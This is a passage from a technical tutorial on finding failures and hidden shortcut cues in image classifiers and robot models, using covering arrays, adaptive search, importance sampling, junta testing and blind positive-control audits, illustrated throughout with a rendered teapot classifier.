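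A tester can safely draw several separate Latin hypercubes and treat each as a single draw. If 19 sets of 16 images are all clean, the chance that a set contains a failure is at most 15% with 95% confidence, and the failure rate per image is therefore also at most 15%. But 304 clean images drawn independently would have given a limit of 1%. A tester who mainly wants an upper limit on the rate of rare failures should therefore use independent draws, and keep evenly spread samples for estimating averages or mapping where failures occur.

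*ROBOGATE* (2026) uses sampling to map where robot arms fail. It ran 20,000 simulations of two arms picking up and placing objects, with a Latin hypercube over eight properties that included friction, mass and the number of obstacles. One arm succeeded in 33.3% of its runs and the other in 74.3%. With so many failures, a bound that assumes no observed failures did not apply, and it was more useful to find where each arm started to fail. *ROBOGATE* then ran another 10,000 simulations in the regions where success rates had been between 30% and 70%. The extra runs make the map more precise, but adding them to the first 20,000 would bias the estimate of the overall failure rate, because their locations were chosen using the earlier results.

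## Adaptive search for failing combinations

An *adaptive search* uses earlier results to choose new tests throughout the search, whereas ROBOGATE did so only for its second round. The tester renders a configuration or a small batch, scores the model's answers, uses the scores to choose what to render next, and repeats until a failure is found or the budget runs out. The search uses results from the model being tested, while Wan and Wang's most successful test order used the failures of other models.

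### Evolutionary search

CMA-ES, short for Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy, searches over numerical settings such as camera position. It draws new settings from a bell-shaped distribution and moves that distribution towards the worst results. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, used it to attack image classifiers with a method they call CMA-Search:

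1. Start with an image that the classifier gets right, and centre the distribution on its settings.
2. Draw a batch of new settings and render them.
3. If the classifier gets any of these images wrong, stop and report it.
4. Otherwise, rank the images by the probability the classifier gives to the right answer.
5. Move the centre towards the settings with the lowest probabilities, and stretch the distribution in the direction where they lie.
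6. Repeat from step 2, for up to 15 rounds.

Suppose the centre has the lamp at 40 degrees and the camera at 1 m. The three worst images in a batch have the lamp at 48, 50 and 55 degrees and the camera at 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 m. Their plain average gives a new centre of 51 degrees and 1.2 m. The three points also lie along a diagonal, so later draws will tend to move the lamp and camera together.

The program has to store only the centre, the spread in each direction and how the settings vary together. It uses only the order of the scores, so probabilities and log-odds give the same search. Unordered levels such as steel and zebra stripes are awkward because the tester has to place them along a number line, which means deciding which ones are neighbours.

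Madan and colleagues trained classifiers on about half a million rendered images, with camera and light settings drawn evenly from fixed ranges. They then searched the same ranges for settings that caused errors. For a ResNet-18, the camera search found an error from 71% of the starting images, with an average change of only 1.83% in the camera's position, and the light search found one from 42%. For three transformer models, the camera search succeeded from 85 or 86% of the starting images.

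The closeness of the errors is more remarkable than the fact that the search found them. The ResNet-18 was only 75% accurate on random images of the same objects, so five random draws would include at least one error 76% of the time. Madan and colleagues searched camera and light settings separately. Each search could combine several camera settings or several light settings, but neither could find a failure that requires a particular camera position together with a particular light.

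### Later searches with rendered scenes and robots

*When Lighting Deceives* (2025) applied CMA-ES to lighting for vision-language models. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, used it on robot-control models in LIBERO, with 10 samples in each of 50 rounds. They searched separately over the rotation of objects, the lighting and the position of a printed picture on the table. These are some of the average failure rates:

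| Model and change | Usual scenes | Random changes | Searched changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, rotation | 4.7% | 42.0% | 68.0% |
| UniVLA, rotation | 7.3% | 49.5% | 88.0% |
| π0.5, rotation | 4.0% | 35.0% | 86.0% |
| π0.5, lighting | 4.0% | 5.0% | 12.0% |

Rotation could turn an object to any angle, which may make some tasks much harder for any robot. But extra training on the scenes the search found cut π0.5's failure rate under rotation from 85.8% to 56.8%, so many of the tasks were probably possible.

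*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (Nugent and Deng, 2026) reports the broadest search covered here. Its scene generators have between 13 and 69 parameters, and one search can vary layout, lighting, shape and pose together. During training, Nugent and Deng run several copies of CMA-ES and regularly restart the weakest, because a copy can get stuck or end up in the same place as another. They evaluate the trained models with up to 2 million queries for an attack on one model and 50 million for an attack across models. Their most complex furniture generator renders 350 scenes a second, so rendering alone would take about 95 minutes for the smaller attack and 40 hours for the larger. Training on the difficult scenes reduced the worst error they could find by a factor of 3.15 on average, compared with training on random scenes.

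### Surrogate models

If each test is slow, it makes sense to think harder before running the next one. A *surrogate* is a cheap statistical model that predicts the score of configurations the tester has not rendered. An *acquisition rule* uses the predictions to pick the next configuration. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) writes out the loop for simulated driving:

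1. Run some starting configurations and store each one with its score.
2. Fit the surrogate to everything in the store.
3. Run the configuration that the acquisition rule ranks highest.
4. Add the result to the store, refit the surrogate and return to step 3.

The surrogate is often a Gaussian process, which, as *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026) explains, gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. For example, a tester looking for low scores might have one teapot image with a predicted score of 3.5 and an uncertainty of 0.5, and another with a predicted score of 4.5 and an uncertainty of 2. If the tester used only the predictions, they would choose the first image. Subtracting the uncertainty from each prediction gives 3.0 and 2.5, so they would instead choose the second, whose score is less certain. Another common rule, *expected improvement*, is to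 choose the configuration with the largest average gain over the best result so far, counting results that are no better as zero gain.

Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, used a simpler surrogate to test robots picking up one of seven objects. The program keeps one archive of scenes, one of scenes with their outcomes and one of failures. Until it has seen both a success and a failure, it picks scenes far from those already tested. After that, it fits a random forest, an average of many decision trees, which estimates each new scene's chance of failure. It generates candidates partly from the archive of failures and runs the one with the highest

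α × chance of failure + (1 − α) × distance from earlier scenes

The distance is scaled to run from 0 to 1. The weight α rises during the test to at most 0.85, so the program explores first and concentrates on likely failures later.

Another version sorts the candidates by their distance from earlier scenes and runs the first one that the surrogate predicts will fail. With 200 scenes per run, the model GR00T-N1.6 failed in 65.3% of the scenes chosen this way (about 131), compared with 35.6% of random scenes (about 71). Choosing scenes by distance alone gave 36.5%, so almost all of the gain came from predicting failures.

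### TESTNAV: severe failures on recognisable inputs

A search that only looks for low scores will produce images that nobody could recognise. Nugent and Deng prevent this by designing every scene to be solvable. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) make the search balance two objectives, *degradation* and *fidelity*. Degradation is the drop in the model's performance when a combination of changes is applied to the whole test set. Fidelity is how closely the changed inputs resemble the originals.

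One combination *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. For example, a 30-point drop at a fidelity of 0.8 dominates a 20-point drop at 0.7, but not a 50-point drop at 0.5. The *Pareto front* is the set of combinations that no other combination dominates, and TESTNAV searches for all of them.

The search uses a standard algorithm called NSGA-II. It starts with 110 random combinations and measures both objectives for each. It then mixes and alters these to produce new ones, rounds them to valid levels, and measures any that are untested. It keeps 110 of the old and new combinations, giving priority to those that few or no others dominate and, among equals, to those in sparsely filled parts of the trade-off.

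Arif and colleagues tested an image classifier, a model that recognises paraphrases, and a code-writing model, the last on two sets of programming problems. Each test had four kinds of change, each with six levels including no change, giving 1,296 combinations. They measured every combination first, so they knew the true front. The search had a limit of 6,480 proposals, five times the number of combinations, but repeated proposals used stored results.

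TESTNAV was compared with three other methods. Random search tries the combinations in random order. Greedy search moves one level at a time to the best neighbour and restarts when it gets stuck. A genetic algorithm mixes and alters combinations, as TESTNAV does. The last two maximise a single score, the lower of degradation and fidelity.

The table gives the average share of the front found over the course of the search, counted by distinct combinations. A method that finds the front sooner scores higher, and a random order should score about 0.5.

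| Task and fidelity measure | TESTNAV | Greedy | Genetic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, SSIM | **0.704** | 0.557 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Images, KID | **0.686** | 0.464 | 0.552 | 0.503 |
| Paraphrases, chrF | 0.646 | 0.638 | **0.693** | 0.526 |
| Paraphrases, BERT-F1 | 0.651 | **0.782** | 0.707 | 0.514 |
| HumanEval code, chrF | 0.729 | 0.742 | **0.753** | 0.502 |
| HumanEval code, BERT-F1 | 0.730 | **0.783** | 0.767 | 0.522 |
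| MBPP code, chrF | **0.697** | 0.681 | 0.640 | 0.514 |
| MBPP code, BERT-F1 | 0.690 | **0.751** | 0.631 | 0.490 |

TESTNAV was clearly best on images but led in only three of the eight rows. Arif and colleagues chose its settings by trying 64 candidates on these same benchmarks, and gave the genetic algorithm the settings that suited TESTNAV. The comparison may therefore make TESTNAV look slightly better than it is.

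TESTNAV needed between 35.8% and 89.3% of the combinations (roughly 464 to 1,157) to find the whole front. At best, it was 2.15 times faster than another method that also found the whole front. The saving is useful if each measurement is slow, but a tester who doesn't already know the front can't tell when the search has found all of it.

Both objectives mattered, but fidelity mattered more. Searching for degradation alone scored between 0.185 and 0.384, worse than random order, because it favoured heavily damaged inputs. Searching for fidelity alone scored between 0.612 and 0.771, so much of TESTNAV's advantage may come from trying mild damage first.

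A single-factor sweep would miss most of the combinations on the image front. With SSIM, which compares each image's structure with the original's, 18 of the 27 combinations changed at least two factors. With KID, which compares whole sets of images, 23 of 27 did.

TESTNAV averages performance over the test set, so it can overlook a combination that makes the model fail on only a few images. TESTNAV also alters existing photographs, text and code. For rendered teapots, similarity to the original would be a poor measure of fidelity, because replacing the wall with the forest changes most of the image but leaves the pot easy to see. Better measures would be how much of the pot is visible, or how often people can name it.

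### Slopes and flat scores

Scores can guide a search only if they differ. For a classifier with redundant cues, each lost cue lowers the score, so the scores can guide the search toward a failure. But that classifier fails so often that random draws find a failure in fewer than two renders on average.

Following a slope in the score helps more when failures are rare. Suppose a classifier's score starts at 5 and drops by half a point for each of five levels (backlight, forest, a distance of 4 m, zebra stripes and an upside-down pose). If the pass mark is 3, the classifier fails only in the one configuration out of 1,024 that has all five. Finding it by rendering configurations in random order takes about 512 images on average. A search that starts with the 16 images of the sweep can combine the five levels that scored 4.5 and find the failure on the 17th image.

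A search can also find the failure hidden by the reversal between camera distance and pose. Turning the spout towards the camera lowers the score from 4 to 3, so the search keeps that change. It then moves the camera closer and finds the failure.

In the backlit forest example, every image scores 5 unless it combines both levels. A search that starts from a random configuration and checks all 15 of its neighbours has a 44% chance of finding a failure. Sixteen independent draws have a 64% chance, and the pairwise covering array is certain to find one. The local search does worst because its images share most of their levels, so they repeat many of the same pairs. If every configuration scores the same except a single bad one that could be anywhere, no way of choosing the next image beats a random order without repeats.

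*Vision-Language Agents for Active Perception in Optics Laboratories* (2026) describes a surrogate-based search that failed to direct a simulated beam past the third of four mirrors, because every setting that missed the final detector received the same score.

Even when two cues are redundant, a pass/fail score doesn't guide the search toward the failing combination, because the robot still passes when either cue is changed alone. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, used only success or failure as the score in a robot grasping task. A version of their search without deliberate exploration did about as well as random sampling, because it depended heavily on the failures in its starting data. Liu and colleagues gave their search more guidance by also scoring how far the robot's movements departed from its usual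 ones. Because a robot can complete a task in an unusual way, they added a large bonus for actual failure.

Nugent and Deng expect difficulty to vary fairly smoothly with their parameters, which would explain why search works well for them. But in their most complex scenes, a small parameter change can move furniture abruptly, because the generator places each object in the nearest free space left by the others. Surrogates also tend to assume smoothness. *ORTHOBO* (2026) warns that if this assumption is wrong, both the predictions and the uncertainty estimates can be systematically biased. If the classifier passes with backlight and passes in the forest, a surrogate fitted to those results may predict with high confidence that it will pass with both.

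A sensible compromise is to start with a covering array, which doesn't need a slope in the scores to follow, and then continue the search from the lowest-scoring images.

### What a search result means

A valid failure found by search proves that the model can fail in that simulated scene, but not that the failure will occur in reality. Parashar and colleagues warn that failures in a low-fidelity simulator may come from its simplifications.

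The share of failures among searched scenes does not measure how often a model fails overall. Kanwal and colleagues write that GR00T-N1.6's success rate "dropped from 64.4% to 34.7%", but the program had chosen harder scenes for the same model. Liu and colleagues show that a high failure rate can be confined to a narrow range of conditions. On one group of tasks, π0.5 failed 98% of the time on rotations from the distribution their search had found, but 18% of the time when they made that distribution ten times wider, the same as for random rotations.

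The number of failures can also mislead, since many may be near copies of each other. When Parashar and colleagues removed the exploration and clustering steps from their method and tested it on driving images, the share of chosen scenes that were failures rose from 24% to 32%, but their measure of how widely the failures were spread fell from 0.78 to 0.48. *DreamTest* (2026), which tests reinforcement-learning agents, excludes exact replays of known failures and separately counts distinct kinds of failure.

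An adaptive search that finds no failures gives no simple upper limit on the failure rate, because its configurations are not independent draws. A tester who also wants a limit can reserve part of the budget for independent random draws and calculate the limit from those draws alone.

### Recovering a failure rate

*Importance sampling* lets the tester draw failures more often than they would normally occur and then correct for it. If p is a configuration's probability in the distribution of interest and q is its probability in the test, the tester gives each failure a weight of p/q, adds up the weights and divides by the total number of draws. This estimate of the failure rate is correct on average as long as q is above zero for every failure that can occur under p.

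Suppose a search has found the backlit forest, and the tester wants the failure rate over all 1,024 teapot configurations. For each image, the tester tosses a coin to decide whether to draw from the backlit forest scenes or from the full set. A backlit forest comes up with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/16 = 17/32, instead of 1/16, so the tester weights each such failure by the ratio of 1/16 to 17/32, which is 2/17. If 106 of 200 images fail, the estimate is 106 × 2/17 ÷ 200, or 6.2%. The true rate is 6.25%, and ordinary random sampling would need about 17 times as many images for the same precision.

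Now suppose the classifier also fails on upside-down steel teapots, which the search never tried, so the true failure rate is 12.1%. If the tester draws only from the backlit forest, every image fails and has a weight of 1/16, so every repeat of the test gives an estimate of exactly 6.25%. This is about half the true rate, but the identical results make it look perfectly precise.

Drawing half of the images from the full set avoids this bias but can still miss a rare weakness. If the second failure occurs in only one of 1,024 configurations, there is a 91% chance that none of the 200 images shows it. The estimate will then be slightly too low, with no sign of the error in the results.

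The tester also has to know q. CMA-ES draws from a known distribution, so weighting is possible in principle, but the weights become very large far from the centre as the distribution narrows. A surrogate search that always runs the highest-ranked configuration has no useful q, because every other configuration has a probability of zero. A simpler approach is to finish the search, then design a separate random sample around what it found.

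### Reducing a failure to its causes

A failing image from a search may differ from the baseline in every factor, even if only two of them matter. In the covering array, restoring the failing image's factors to their baseline values one at a time was enough to identify the backlit forest as the cause. This can go wrong if the image has two separate causes of failure. Suppose the image shows an upside-down steel pot in a backlit forest, and either pair (upside-down and steel, or backlit and forest) is enough to make the classifier fail. Restoring any one factor leaves at least one pair in place, so the classifier still fails and no factor appears to matter.

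To avoid this problem, the tester keeps each restoration that leaves the image failing. Restoring the light doesn't fix the image, so the tester leaves the light at its baseline level, then does the same with the background. Restoring either the pose or the texture now makes the image pass, so the tester undoes those two restorations and identifies the upside-down steel pot as one cause. The tester then finds the other cause by rendering the original image with only the pose and texture restored.

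With many factors, it is quicker to restore them in groups, an approach that programmers know as *delta debugging*. For one of Nugent and Deng's scenes with 69 parameters, a tester with a passing baseline could proceed as follows:

1. List the parameters in any order and restore the first half. If the image still fails, restore more of the list. If it passes, restore fewer. Repeated halving takes at most seven renders to find a parameter whose restoration turns a failure into a pass.
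2. Keep that parameter at its failing value and restore all the others. If the image fails, this parameter is enough by itself.
3. If it passes, go back to the last failing image and repeat the halving on the parameters further down the list, keeping the one already found.

A failure that needs two parameters takes at most 16 renders to reduce this way, instead of 69. The tester should then restore each remaining parameter one at a time, in case an interaction has left an unnecessary one in the set. If the model answers partly at random, each step needs several runs, because a single chance pass could make the search continue in the wrong half of the list.

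The cause identified also depends on the baseline. A zebra-striped teapot may pass when its surface changes to white glaze but still fail when it changes to steel, so blaming only the stripes would be too narrow. Rendering the reduced combination with a few other surfaces, and then with new teapots, shows how far the weakness extends.

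## What a clean test says about hidden cue reliance

Suppose the teapot classifier passes the covering array, the random draws and the adaptive search. The tester still has to decide what to claim. The table lists five possible claims, starting with the easiest to support.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier passed these configurations. | A log of the images and answers | The renderer drew what the log describes, and the classifier would give the same answers again. |
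| No combination of t levels makes it fail on these teapots. | A clean covering array of strength t for each teapot | A combination that causes failures does so whatever the other settings are. |
| It fails on less than a share p of images from distribution D. | Enough clean draws from D | The draws are independent, and D resembles the images in use. |
| Its output does not depend on factor i. | Matched pairs at every setting of the other factors | The renderer changes nothing else, and the tested levels and teapots represent the rest. |
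| It uses no unnoticed shortcut. | No finite test is enough. | The tester would have to rule out cues that nobody has listed. |

Relying on even a log of passes means assuming that the tests would pass again. A few of the passing tests that Wan and Wang repeated gave a different result when rerun.

If a classifier passes every image in a covering array of strength 2, no pair of levels causes a failure every time, because each pair appears in at least one of those images. A pair could still cause failures in other images. For example, a classifier that fails only on backlit forest scenes with a white pot would pass all 16 images in the grid, because the grid's only backlit forest scene has a zebra-striped pot.

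Proving a harder claim does not always prove the easier ones. For example, a classifier that answers "vase" to every image depends on none of the five factors, but it fails every time.

### Why no finite test rules out an unnoticed shortcut

Suppose one classifier has no shortcuts and passes all 1,024 configurations. A second gives the same scores on every image, except that it labels any pot with a yellow price sticker a "vase", because vases had stickers in its training photographs and teapots didn't. No configuration includes a sticker, so the two classifiers produce identical logs, and any rule that clears one based on those logs also clears the other.

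The tester could add stickers to the renderer, but the same argument would then apply to a chipped lid or a tablecloth. Testing every possible image would avoid this problem in principle, but there are 256^150,528 possible colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, a number with more than 362,000 digits. Even the answers to all of them wouldn't show which cues were shortcuts, because that depends on what the cues predicted in the training data.

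Training doesn't produce arbitrary classifiers. A network is more likely to learn a cue that appears in thousands of training images than one that appears in three. This is a good reason to worry more about white glaze than about stickers, but it comes from knowledge of the training data, not from the clean test.

### Reliance without failure

A classifier can also rely on a cue in the test and still answer correctly every time. Suppose it gives 3 points for the shape of a teapot and 2 for a grey wall, with a pass mark of 3. It scores 5 in front of the wall and 3 everywhere else, so it passes all 1,024 configurations even though the background accounts for all the variation in its score.

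The reliance becomes a problem when a change that the test didn't cover weakens the shape cue. If a broken spout lowers the score by 1 point, the classifier still recognises the pot in front of the wall, where it scores 4, but not in the kitchen, where it scores 2.

Pass rates alone can't reveal reliance even when some images fail. If a classifier recognises 90% of teapots in front of the wall and 90% in front of the forest, changing the background may reverse the result for anywhere from none to 20% of them, and only matched pairs can show how many.

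Matched pairs work best when the tester also records margins. A flip proves that the answer depends on whatever changed between the two images, but the absence of flips may only mean that the change was too small to overcome the margin. Almost any change to an image moves a network's score a little, so the claim "the output does not depend on the light" is nearly always false if taken literally. The tester should therefore decide in advance how large a change in score counts, then report how often the pairs exceed that threshold. If none of 300 random pairs exceeds it, the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.

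### What a clean test leaves open

Matched pairs can't reveal reliance on a cue that is in both images. Suppose every 3D teapot has an unnaturally smooth surface, and the classifier relies on smoothness. The score never changes, because no renderer setting makes the pot rougher. Sarkar acknowledges this limit of his method, which audits only the factors the generator exposes. Using 3D models from several sources, or a second renderer, would vary some of these cues without the tester having to name them.

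A clean test also doesn't cover the values between levels unless the tester knows how fast the score can change. Suppose the tester renders a pot from four camera angles, 90 degrees apart, and the margin is 2 at each. If the margin can never change by more than 0.1 per degree, it stays positive for 20 degrees on either side of each angle. That leaves a gap of 50 degrees between neighbouring angles, and closing the gaps would take nine angles. But the limit of 0.1 has to come from a proof about the renderer and the network, because measurements give only a lower bound on the maximum slope.

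Interactions above the tested order are easier to count. The grid of 16 images leaves out 480 of the 640 triples. Wan and Wang's models still failed some combinations after passing much larger sets of joint tests. Rendering all 1,024 configurations covers every combination, but only for the teapot in the images.

A renderer can also change two cues when the tester changes one setting. Moving the camera from 1 m to 2 m halves the pot's width in the image and brings more of the wall into view. If the smaller pot lowers the classifier's score by 1 point and the extra wall raises it by 1 point, the score stays the same and distance appears to have no effect, even though the classifier relies on both cues. To separate them, the tester can double the size of the pot at 2 m, so it looks as large as it did at 1 m.

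Carrying any of these claims over to photographs needs separate evidence, such as a comparison of matched renders and photographs.

### Junta testing

Computer scientists have made precise the claim that an output depends on only a few factors by studying *k-juntas*, functions that depend on at most k of their n variables. In *junta testing*, an algorithm chooses inputs, reads the outputs and decides whether to accept the function as a k-junta.

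No algorithm can do this perfectly without trying nearly every input, so the definition allows some error. A function is *ε-far* from being a k-junta if every k-junta disagrees with it on at least a share ε of inputs. The algorithm must accept any k-junta with probability at least 2/3 and reject any ε-far function with probability at least 2/3. It may accept or reject any other function.

Fischer, Kindler and colleagues (2003), in *Testing juntas*, showed that the number of inputs needed doesn't depend on n. Their tests take between about k²/ε and k⁴/ε inputs, apart from logarithmic factors. Blais (2009), in *Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally*, reduced this to the order of k/ε + k log k. His algorithm also works for variables with any finite number of values, so it can handle poses and textures:

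1. Divide the variables at random into many groups. At the start, none of the groups is known to matter.
2. Draw a random configuration. Make a second one that keeps the values in the groups already known to matter and redraws all the others.
3. If the outputs differ, at least one redrawn group matters. Find one by repeated halving, as in delta debugging, and add it to the known groups.
4. Reject the function as soon as more than k groups are known to matter. Accept it if this hasn't happened after 12(k + 1)/ε rounds.

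Suppose a renderer has 69 parameters, and the tester wants to check that a classifier's answer depends on at most three of them, with ε at 1%. The algorithm runs for up to 4,800 rounds, which takes 9,600 renders, plus a few dozen more for the halving. The maximum number of rounds would be the same with 690 parameters.

These constants are generous. Suppose the classifier is 1% far from every 3-junta and the tester gives each parameter its own group. Then each round has at least a 1% chance of finding a new parameter until the tester has found four, so 773 rounds give a 95% chance of finding all four and rejecting the claim.

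Step 2 compares a matched pair, except that it redraws many factors at once. Fischer and colleagues measure dependence by the average variance that remains when the other variables are fixed, which is the total effect before dividing by the overall variance.

The guarantee covers only dependence larger than ε. A classifier that fails in only one of the 1,024 teapot configurations depends on all five factors, but it agrees with a classifier that always answers "teapot" on 99.9% of images. With ε at 1%, the algorithm may well accept that the answer depends on none of them.

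The guarantee also depends on the distribution used to measure distance. The classifier that fails on backlit forest scenes gives an answer other than "teapot" on 6.25% of uniform random images, but on only 0.02% of the images in the online shop. With ε at 1%, it is therefore far from constant in the uniform test and close to constant in the shop. Blais's result holds for any distribution in which the factors are independent. *Junta Distance Approximation with Sub-Exponential Queries* (2021) cites later algorithms that don't assume a uniform distribution and need about k/ε inputs, but they still measure distance under some distribution. *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* (2026) gives a test for continuous factors that takes about k log k/ε inputs, and it too is guaranteed to reject only functions that are ε-far.

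A tester needs fewer inputs if it can choose each one after seeing the earlier results. Chen, Servedio and colleagues (2017) proved in *Settling the query complexity of non-adaptive junta testing* that an algorithm that fixes all its inputs in advance needs at least about k^1.5/ε inputs for a wide range of k and ε.

Real networks are rarely exact juntas, since almost any factor will change an answer now and then, so the standard algorithms may reject a classifier that is very close to a junta. *New Lower Bounds for Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing* (Chen and Patel, 2023) proves that distinguishing functions close to a k-junta from functions far from one can take more inputs than any polynomial in k and the inverse of the gap. With five factors, running matched pairs for each is simpler. Junta testing becomes useful when there are dozens of parameters, but even then it covers only the parameters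 on the list, which doesn't include the price sticker.

### Neuron coverage

*Neuron coverage* is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test image, so it might seem to avoid the need for a list. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed it as a measure of how comprehensive a test is, by analogy with the share of a program's lines that its tests run. The 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

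In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage finds more faults. They took two methods that search for small image changes that make a network fail, and added a reward for activating a wider range of neurons. They used these methods to generate 2,095 test sets for eight networks, then compared coverage with the share of images that caused an error.

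Only 2 of the 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and errors found, while 33 showed a negative one. The images also tended to look less natural as coverage rose. The researchers caution that this is a lack of correlation rather than causation, and they don't call the measure useless. All the errors came from adversarial attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how coverage relates to shortcuts.

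Coverage probably helps little with detecting shortcuts, though, because a neuron that responds to white glaze counts as covered as soon as one white pot appears, whether or not the answer depends on it. A neuron that stays inactive throughout might respond to something missing from the test images, so it could be worth investigating, but the percentage by itself doesn't identify the cue.

A later measure called NLC drops the threshold and uses the spread of the neurons' outputs and the correlations between them. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, found that adding tests can lower NLC. If two images give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, their variance is 100. Adding images with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

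NLC deals with this by ignoring any image that would lower its value, so the result depends on the order of the images. In the same example, starting with +5 and −5 gives a final value of 62.5, and starting with +10 and −10 gives 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets, the lowest value was up to 10.42% below the highest. Pairwise coverage avoids both problems, because a new image can't remove a pair that an earlier one covered, and coverage can't exceed 100%.

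### Planted shortcuts as positive controls

Kim and colleagues recommend judging a coverage measure by how it responds to tests that find more or fewer faults, real or planted. They would prefer real faults, but say that no comprehensive benchmark of these exists yet for neural networks. In one experiment, they used a program to create 101 faulty versions of an image classifier. Ordinary test images exposed 44 of them, and slightly altered images exposed 46. Earlier researchers had assumed that the altered images were a weaker test because the alterations didn't change the original network's predictions.

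A tester can check a shortcut audit in the same way. The planted fault is a known shortcut, and the experiment is a *positive control*, meaning a case in which the right result is to find something:

1. One person copies the classifier many times and trains some of the copies further so that they learn a shortcut.
2. The same person confirms, with images that contain the cue, that each shortcut took hold.
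3. A second person audits every copy without knowing which ones have a shortcut, or how many do.
4. They compare notes and report the detection rate for each kind of shortcut, along with the false alarms on copies that have none.

The audit has to be blind because an auditor who knows about a planted forest shortcut will look harder at forests. Sarkar's planted faults are a useful start, but each involved only one nuisance factor, and he doesn't describe his audits as blind.

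A trainer can plant a conjunction in a copy, such as "backlit objects in front of a forest are vases", by using only vases in those scenes. This alone would make vases more common among all backlit images, so the copy might learn to rely on the backlight by itself. The trainer can prevent this by using fewer vases in the other backlit scenes and the other forest scenes, and more in scenes with neither feature. Vases and teapots then remain equally common under each kind of light and against each background, and only the combination predicts the object.

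Suppose the original classifier passes all 1,024 configurations, and the trainer makes 100 copies. Sixty have a planted shortcut that makes them fail on every teapot when a particular set of one, two or three non-baseline levels is present. Another 20 answer "vase" when the image has a certain watermark, which the renderer never draws. The last 20 have no planted shortcut. The auditor runs both the single-factor sweep and the pairwise grid, each with 16 images of one teapot, and reports a shortcut if a copy fails on any image.

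| Planted shortcut | Copies | Found by the sweep | Found by the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Two levels together | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Three levels together | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Watermark | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| None (false alarms) | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The 4 is typical, because the grid includes 60 (22%) of the 270 triples in which all three levels are off the baseline. The other results follow from the designs. In a real control experiment, planted shortcuts would fail on some teapots and not others, so the auditor would have to measure all of these rates.

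Twenty copies of each kind give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. Detecting all 20 gives 95% confidence that the rate is at least 86%. Detecting 4 of 20 gives a 95% interval from 6% to 44%.

The higher the detection rate, the more a clean result should lower the tester's suspicion of a shortcut. A tester might start out thinking there is a 30% chance that the real classifier has a two-level shortcut like the planted ones. If the grid detects at least 86% of these, a clean result lowers that probability to 6% or less. The detection rate for three-level shortcuts is 20%, so a clean result lowers the probability of one only from 30% to 26%.

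A single overall rate would be misleading, because it depends on which shortcuts the trainer chose to plant. The grid found 44 of the 80 planted shortcuts, or 55%. Without the watermarks, the same grid would have found 44 of 60, or 73%.

None of these rates applies to a cue that nobody thought to plant. The watermark result shows that the audit can miss a whole kind of cue, but not how many other kinds it misses or how likely the real classifier is to use them. Natural shortcuts may also be weaker than planted ones, or mixed with legitimate cues. A high detection rate is therefore good evidence that the audit works on the kinds of shortcut tested, and a low rate is a good reason to distrust a clean result.

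### Auditing a corrected model again

Further training changes the function the tester measured, so earlier passing results no longer apply. Removing one shortcut can even make a classifier fail more often.

The classifier with redundant cues fails in 576 of the 1,024 configurations. If a developer removes only its reliance on the wall, it needs both the shape (1 point) and the white glaze (2 points) to reach the pass mark of 3, so it fails in the 768 configurations without the white glaze. A developer who retested only the background would conclude that the correction had worked, because the background no longer affects the score.

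The correction can also increase reliance on other cues, as when Sarkar's network became more sensitive to camera angle after training against background clutter. The new audit should therefore cover every factor. The images that caused failures before are worth keeping as a quick check for old faults. But the developer may have trained on them, so estimating the new failure rate requires fresh random draws.

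Sarkar recommends repeating the audit after each correction until no important fault remains. Each audit then has to be stricter, because repeated audits give a faulty model more chances to pass. With up to five audits, 459 fresh draws in each would keep the overall risk of approving a model that fails 1% of the time below 5%.

### A model coverage statement

A *coverage claim* states what a set of tests rules out and under what conditions. The following example is for a hypothetical audit of a teapot classifier. The audit uses 3,048 renders, which would take one worker about 13 hours at 15 seconds each.

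> This statement applies to version 3 of the classifier and to five factors with four levels each: object pose, camera distance, light direction, background and surface texture. An image passes if "teapot" receives the highest score. One teapot passed in all 1,024 configurations, and another 14 each passed a grid of 16 images that includes every pair of levels. The tester also drew 300 configurations at random, with all levels equally likely and a new teapot chosen at random from the same library each time. All 300 passed, so with 95% confidence the failure rate for images drawn this way is below 1%, though it may be higher for a different mix of images. Starting from each of these 300 images, the tester then moved each factor in turn to a different random level. No answer changed, but changing the background moved the margin by more than 1 point, a threshold set in advance, in 72 of the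 300 pairs (24%, with a 95% interval of 19–29%), and changing the texture did so in 54 (18%, 14–23%). The classifier therefore relies on both, although this caused no failures in the test. Changing pose, distance or light never moved the margin that far, so the rate for each is below 1%, with 95% confidence for each limit separately. In a blind trial on 100 copies of the classifier, this audit found all 60 shortcuts planted in the five factors, missed all 20 planted in a watermark, and raised no false alarms on the 20 copies without a planted shortcut. The audit did not test other levels, values between levels, cues that the renderer cannot change, or photographs. It cannot separate cues that one setting changes together, such as the size of the pot in the image and the amount of background in view. It does not show that the classifier is free of unnoticed shortcuts, and any further training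 makes this statement out of date.
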